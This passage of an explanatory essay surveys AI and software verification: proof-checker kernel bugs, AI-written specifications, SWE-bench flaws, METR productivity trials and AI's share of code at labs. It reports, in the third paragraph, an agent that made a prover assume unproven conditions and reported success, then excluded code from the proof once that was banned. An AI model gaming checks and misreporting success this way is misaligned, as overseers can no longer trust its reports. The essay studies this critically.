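Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. He blames kernel bugs on designs that put too much into the kernel, though he notes that Isabelle has had such bugs too. A specialised AI from OpenAI later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This partly counters Paulson's pessimism about second checkers, since a current one would have stopped an attacker who used any of those mistakes.

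AI is also helping to repair the checkers. De Moura reports that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new kernel in Lean and proved it consistent. The new kernel checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Its consistency proof relies on the official kernel, which checked it, but a false proof would now usually have to exploit faults in both kernels. A translation into the language Rust protects against bugs in Lean's compiler and runtime.

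An AI can sometimes make a proof appear to succeed without exploiting a bug. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof instead. A person noticed both tricks. An automatic search for such commands helps, but some programs use them legitimately.

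The checker is probably the easiest of the four problems to solve. A kernel is a fairly small program with a precise purpose, millions of proofs depend on it, and both attackers and defenders can now use AI to look for its mistakes.

### Programs that are easier to specify than to write

The sceptic's argument is weakest for software whose purpose can be stated in a few lines. Lean-zip's short theorem covers intricate code. A file system must leave each change either complete or absent after a power cut, a requirement that is easy to state but hard to guarantee. In cryptography, published standards often define the right answer exactly. Philipp's agents proved that their code for X25519, a widely used method for agreeing on a secret key, computes the mathematical operation in the method's definition. Wayne gives CompCert as another example.

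Short specifications still need care. Two functions that returned every file unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem, since decompressing the result would give back the original. Users also need the compressed file to be smaller, which is easy to test, and to follow the standard format, which needs a longer specification.

Keles, who had argued for testing alongside proof in *Test, don't (just) verify* in December 2025, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state exactly what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. By November 2026 he was very optimistic about verification, though he wanted people to name the properties they had proved instead of calling software "formally verified", which would prevent much of the confusion about AI-written proofs. His comparison also suggests that proofs will help most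 in shared components such as databases, compilers and encryption libraries, because one good specification can serve the millions of programs that use them.

Even without a full specification, programmers know some things that users don't want. Wayne's examples are random crashes and security holes. Runtime Verification rewrote part of a Linux parser in Rust and proved that no input could make it perform an operation with undefined results, which attackers often exploit. Rust already prevents most such operations, so the proof added less than it would have for C. Philipp's figures suggest that this kind of proof now takes much less labour. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write one encryption program and prove that it wouldn't crash, and an AI agent did comparable work with about six hours of supervision. That reduction makes it easier to justify proving such a weak property,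 though this is only one comparison.

### Turning old fixes into specifications

Existing tests contain a lot of information about what people want, and AI can turn some of it into specifications. Anthropic's crash proofs did this with fuzz tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did it for 500 reported problems that programmers had already fixed in real Python projects. In one, a plotting program cut off the top of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch a point, because without the second condition a frame that was far too large would pass.

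For each problem, an AI agent saw the report, the tests and the correct fix, and wrote a specification. It then translated the code from before and after the fix into a language suited to proof. The researchers accepted the specification only if the fixed code met it and the original code didn't. Other agents tried to write faulty programs that would also meet the specification. The method also worked on 242 of 266 larger tasks.

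The specifications were valuable. Judged by the projects' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0 per cent of the problems when it had only the report, and 95.1 per cent on average when it also had the specification. Telling it only which functions to change raised the score to 88.2 per cent, so about seven points came from the rest of the specification. When Claude had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

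Ma and colleagues conclude that writing specifications is the bottleneck. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the bottleneck. The agent that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the correct fix, while Claude had only a report that was often vague. No description of the problem included some of the missing information, so an expert would have had to ask for it.

### How well LLMs write specifications

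On the same problems, between 46 and 61 per cent of Claude's specifications passed an audit by other AI agents, depending on the verification language. Most failures occurred because Claude left out some of the functions that the fix had to change. It usually described the remaining functions correctly.

Earlier results look much worse. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a benchmark in which LLMs write specifications for 700 small Java programs. A verifier could confirm only about 10 per cent of the specifications, or 16.6 per cent with the best prompts, and fewer than 10 per cent for programs with loops. FormalBench tested whether the specification fitted the code, which is easier than testing whether it fits what somebody wanted the code to do.

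Some later scores are low partly because of how researchers measured them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested models from late 2025 on 164 short programming problems. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 28 per cent. But for a specification to count, an LLM had to prove that it gave the right verdict on many examples. When human experts wrote the specifications, the best LLM could do this for only 30 per cent of the problems, so Gemini's score was close to what the experts could have scored. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, asked for descriptions of whole systems, and the strongest model got 16 per cent right. When they told the models which names to use, the best score rose to 26 per cent, so some failures came from wrong guesses at the names.

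In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the case that matters most in practice, where nobody knows whether the code is right (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*). They gave three LLMs 1,403 C programs, each with a requirement in English, and didn't say that 903 of the programs were faulty. The LLMs wrote a specification that clearly matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. When a faulty program passed verification, the LLM had more often copied the program's mistake into the specification than written a specification that was too weak.

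Wang and colleagues found that the strongest model, GPT-5.5, was hardly better than the others at matching the requirement, scoring 26 per cent against their 24 or 25. For a more practical comparison using the same figures, suppose half of all programs are faulty and a programmer trusts those that pass verification against the LLM's specification.

| Model | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is correct |
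|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |

By this measure the stronger model was much more useful, though 87 per cent is far below what people expect from a proof. GPT-5.5's real score could be higher, because the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and 42 per cent of its valid specifications were too complicated for their method to classify.

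The results suggest improvement since FormalBench. When GPT-5.5 was given only correct C code, the verifier confirmed 37 per cent of its specifications overall and 36 per cent of those for programs with simple loops. The languages and programs differ from FormalBench's, so this is weaker evidence than a repeat of the same test. Nobody has yet shown that LLMs have improved as much on specifications as they have on proofs.

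### A human task or a learnable one?

Progress on specifications has probably been slower because a proof assistant can't check whether a specification matches what someone wants. Researchers are now trying to build a substitute for that check.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one LLM translate a specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second LLM compare the two English texts. In one example the requirement was to remove the first item from a list, but the back-translation described removing the last. With good and bad specifications weighted equally, the method judged 88 to 93 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 80 to 84 per cent when one LLM compared the requirement directly with the specification. In a related test the strongest LLM gained almost nothing from the method, which suggests that better models are learning to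 make the comparison themselves.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes another check, in which an LLM writes the specification separately in two formal languages and a program accepts it only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. A wrong specification will still pass if the LLM misunderstands the requirement the same way both times, but accidental slips are less likely to match.

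Translating a clear requirement into a formal specification therefore looks like another task that models can learn. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that already write specifications of real system code without human help, so that software can search the specifications for bugs. Deciding what to require is different, because there may be no answer until somebody chooses one. An LLM can help by asking questions or showing what each choice would do. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) studies such questioning with simulated developers, so it doesn't show how well the method works with real ones.

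## How much of ordinary software work has AI taken over?

Most programmers never write a formal specification. They work from a bug report or a customer's request, change the program, run some tests and ask a colleague to approve the result. AI now writes most of the new code at some large companies, but writing code is only part of that work. To estimate how much of the work AI has taken over, researchers have given models old bugs to fix, timed programmers with and without AI, measured AI's share of the code, and checked whether AI companies are making faster progress. Their answers range from most of the work to very little.

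### Fixing old bugs

The best-known test, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported in an open-source Python project and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass two sets of tests that the model never sees, one for the reported fault and one to check that nothing else broke. The best model in 2023 solved about 2 per cent of the problems.

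Some of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a cleaner set of 500, chosen from 1,699 that software engineers checked. The best score on this set rose from about 33 per cent in August 2024 to 74.9 per cent a year later, but only to 80.9 per cent over the next six months, which looked like the start of a plateau.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes much of this to the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 problems that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. If all 82 are practically impossible, a model can't fairly score more than about 84 per cent.

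Some models solved problems with these flaws because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it referred to release notes that described the change the tests required. A model that solved 400 problems, including 31 like these, would have solved 369 of the 418 fair ones, or 88 per cent. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

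OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some of their tests reject correct work, and others are so weak that an unfinished fix can pass.

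Even so, most of the improvement must be real. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it solved 587 tasks. Even if those included every broken task, it solved 338 of the sound ones, or 70 per cent. The earlier score of 23.3 per cent means 170 tasks solved, which is at most 35 per cent of the sound ones. So success on short fixes did carry over to longer ones, and in less than a year the harder test was no longer useful for measuring progress.

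### Would anyone accept the fix?

Even when a change passes the tests, a real project's maintainers must agree to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. Even after METR adjusted for their strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

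As a baseline, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR counted that rate as a score of 100. On this scale, a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. The models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written, such as by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. The models were getting better at the harder tasks that remained, even when the share of accepted fixes barely changed.

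Over the whole period, the maintainers' score rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, so there is little evidence that the gap is widening.

METR doesn't think the rejections show a basic limit on what the models can do. A human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, but each model had one attempt. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. On the other hand, the maintainers were judging fixes much simpler than a new feature or a redesign. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

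### Timing programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. This mistaken impression, which Bowley (2026) stresses in *METR’s developer productivity research*, is a good reason to distrust any self-reported productivity figure.

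The slowdown is over. The best models at the time of the slowdown had a time horizon of about an hour, and today's best models can manage tasks more than twenty times as long.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less (METR, 2026). Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The blogger TFD (2026) analysed both groups together in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6 per cent speed-up, or 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial time saving.

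METR considers its results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

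A few missing tasks can make a large difference to a trial's result. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each without AI and 3.8 hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If the programmer submits only the nine, the measured saving is 5 per cent, while the saving on all ten is 35 per cent.

Adding the missing tasks could also exaggerate the benefit, though. A programmer may use AI to finish in two hours a 20-hour task that nobody would have thought worth 20 hours. The two hours may be well spent, but AI didn't save 18 hours of work. This is probably one reason why respondents to a METR survey (2026) reported a typical threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey respondents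 and trial participants did different work, so both findings could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Epoch AI used a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It looked at the code that individual programmers added each day to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write it without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimate for a programmer's output was more than 24 hours. This is strong evidence of a large speed-up on those days, although it relies on the models' estimates and comes from a team unusually good at using AI.

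### Ninety per cent of the code

Nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole software industry, and the largest figures come from the companies that build AI. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed at the company in September 2026. It also reports that the amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. At Google, AI generated 75 per cent of new code in April, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, in which respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

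These percentages measure who wrote the program's text, which is a poor guide to who did the work. By the same measure, the FORTRAN compiler had taken over more than half of programming on IBM's 704 computers by 1958, yet the number of programmers kept growing.

Anthropic has also estimated AI's share of the work itself. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. To "lead" a task means to complete most of it from a general instruction, with a person supervising. About 90 per cent of the work was done in "collaboration" with Claude, meaning Claude did large pieces of it under close direction. These shares are a much better measure of automation than lines of code. But Anthropic's own models rated the work, and the shares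 don't show how many hours people saved, since supervision takes time too.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

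A simple formula of the kind economists use shows why the increase in research is so much smaller than the increase in code. If *w* is the weight of code in research, between 0 and 1, and nothing else changes, then

*increase in research = (increase in code)ʷ*

If *w* is one-third, an invented value, eight times as much code doubles the research, and 45 times as much multiplies it by 3.6. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. For 45 times as much code to produce less than twice as much research, *w* would have to be below 0.18. More likely, the average line of code is worth much less than it was in 2024, because agents now write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

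### Are the AI companies getting faster?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. If AI had taken over most of this work, progress should have sped up considerably at the companies that use it most. The report found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Decrypt's news report on the findings adds that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

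The bottleneck formula explains how this can happen at a company where AI writes most of the code. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them, and decide what the results mean, and faster coding does little to shorten the wait.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded much more impressed a month later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, not an AI that rebuilds itself without help.

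Kavukcuoglu's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could be doing a lot of the work on each new model while the pace stays the same, if further improvements are harder to find. A company could also release models more often without improving them faster. The report is better evidence than an interview for the period it covers, but it can't rule out an acceleration since then.

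The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic, including METR's estimate that the pace has doubled, is stronger but hard to check. METR's evaluators saw a lot of internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. The headline of Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting a drastic acceleration to be "imminent", which implies that it hasn't happened yet.

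Public records of progress are mixed too. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration in the discovery of mathematical results and software security flaws, but none in the optimisation of algorithms. One of the records it examined is for the fastest training of a small language model. People had already used LLMs to set some of these speed records, and METR was puzzled that the overall pace had not changed.

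### What programmers still do

Checking code is now a large part of the job. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who used to spend half an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need over 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much. People must therefore be letting AI review much of the code, or reading it less carefully.

Programmers also have to find out what others want. Bug reports commonly leave out requirements, because people write them for colleagues who can reply with questions. Such omissions were among the flaws that spoiled SWE-bench. A test that allows no questions also can't measure whether a model would ask the right ones.

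AI's effect on the quality of a program over many years is least certain. Duplicated or confusing code does most of its harm after a maintainer has reviewed it, when somebody has to change it. In 2025 Google's DORA team, which surveys software workers, linked greater use of AI to faster delivery but less stable software. AI has written most of the code at leading companies for only about a year, which is too short to judge that code's long-term quality.

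AI can do some large maintenance jobs. Models have moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to a different programming language in a week. The result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the old version showed exactly what the new one should do. It supplied both the requirements and a way to check the work, neither of which a team has when it adds a new feature.

Models may be improving at tasks that are hard to check even when people keep rejecting their work. In 2026 an AI safety researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write a program that reproduced an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two players, one of them lying, argue about which digit a picture shows and take turns revealing pixels to a judge, who sees only six. The researcher gave each model three attempts and scored them against 14 requirements.

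Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but counting only complete successes would show several years of failure followed by a sudden jump. Shortly before GPT-5, models were writing programs that looked right but contained mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent.

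The researcher suggests that models may be making similar hidden progress at designing experiments and choosing research ideas. That is possible, but the evidence comes from a single task that newer models could already do. It shows that a long run of failures can hide progress, but it doesn't show that every such run ends in success. Scoring partial progress on tasks that models still fail would show whether they are improving.

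### The four claims, applied to software

AI can now do much of a programmer's work, including writing most of the code and making many small repairs. Optimists predicted this correctly, while sceptics expected models to stall after simple fragments of code. There is much less evidence that AI can handle unclear requirements or maintain a program over many years.

The optimists were less accurate about dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. That autumn AI was generating about half of Google's new code, and the following April it was generating three-quarters. Amodei's forecast was too early for software in general, but at the leading companies it looks off by about a year or two, compared with thirty years for Simon's chess forecast.

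AI has removed much less of the job than its share of the code suggests, because writing code is only part of the job. The most direct estimate of how much work AI carries out is 26 per cent, at Anthropic, which uses AI more than almost any other company. That share grew from almost nothing in six months, so the estimate could soon be out of date, but in the autumn of 2026 people still directed or closely supervised most of the work.

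The claim that people will work less has the weakest support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly a fifth between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. AI may well have contributed, because it is best at the well-defined tasks that firms used to give beginners. But the fall began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates had risen, so AI can't explain all of it. The records also stop before agents were writing most of the code anywhere, and they count jobs rather than hours. Some programmers in METR's second trial said they used the time an agent saved them to start another task while it worked on the first.
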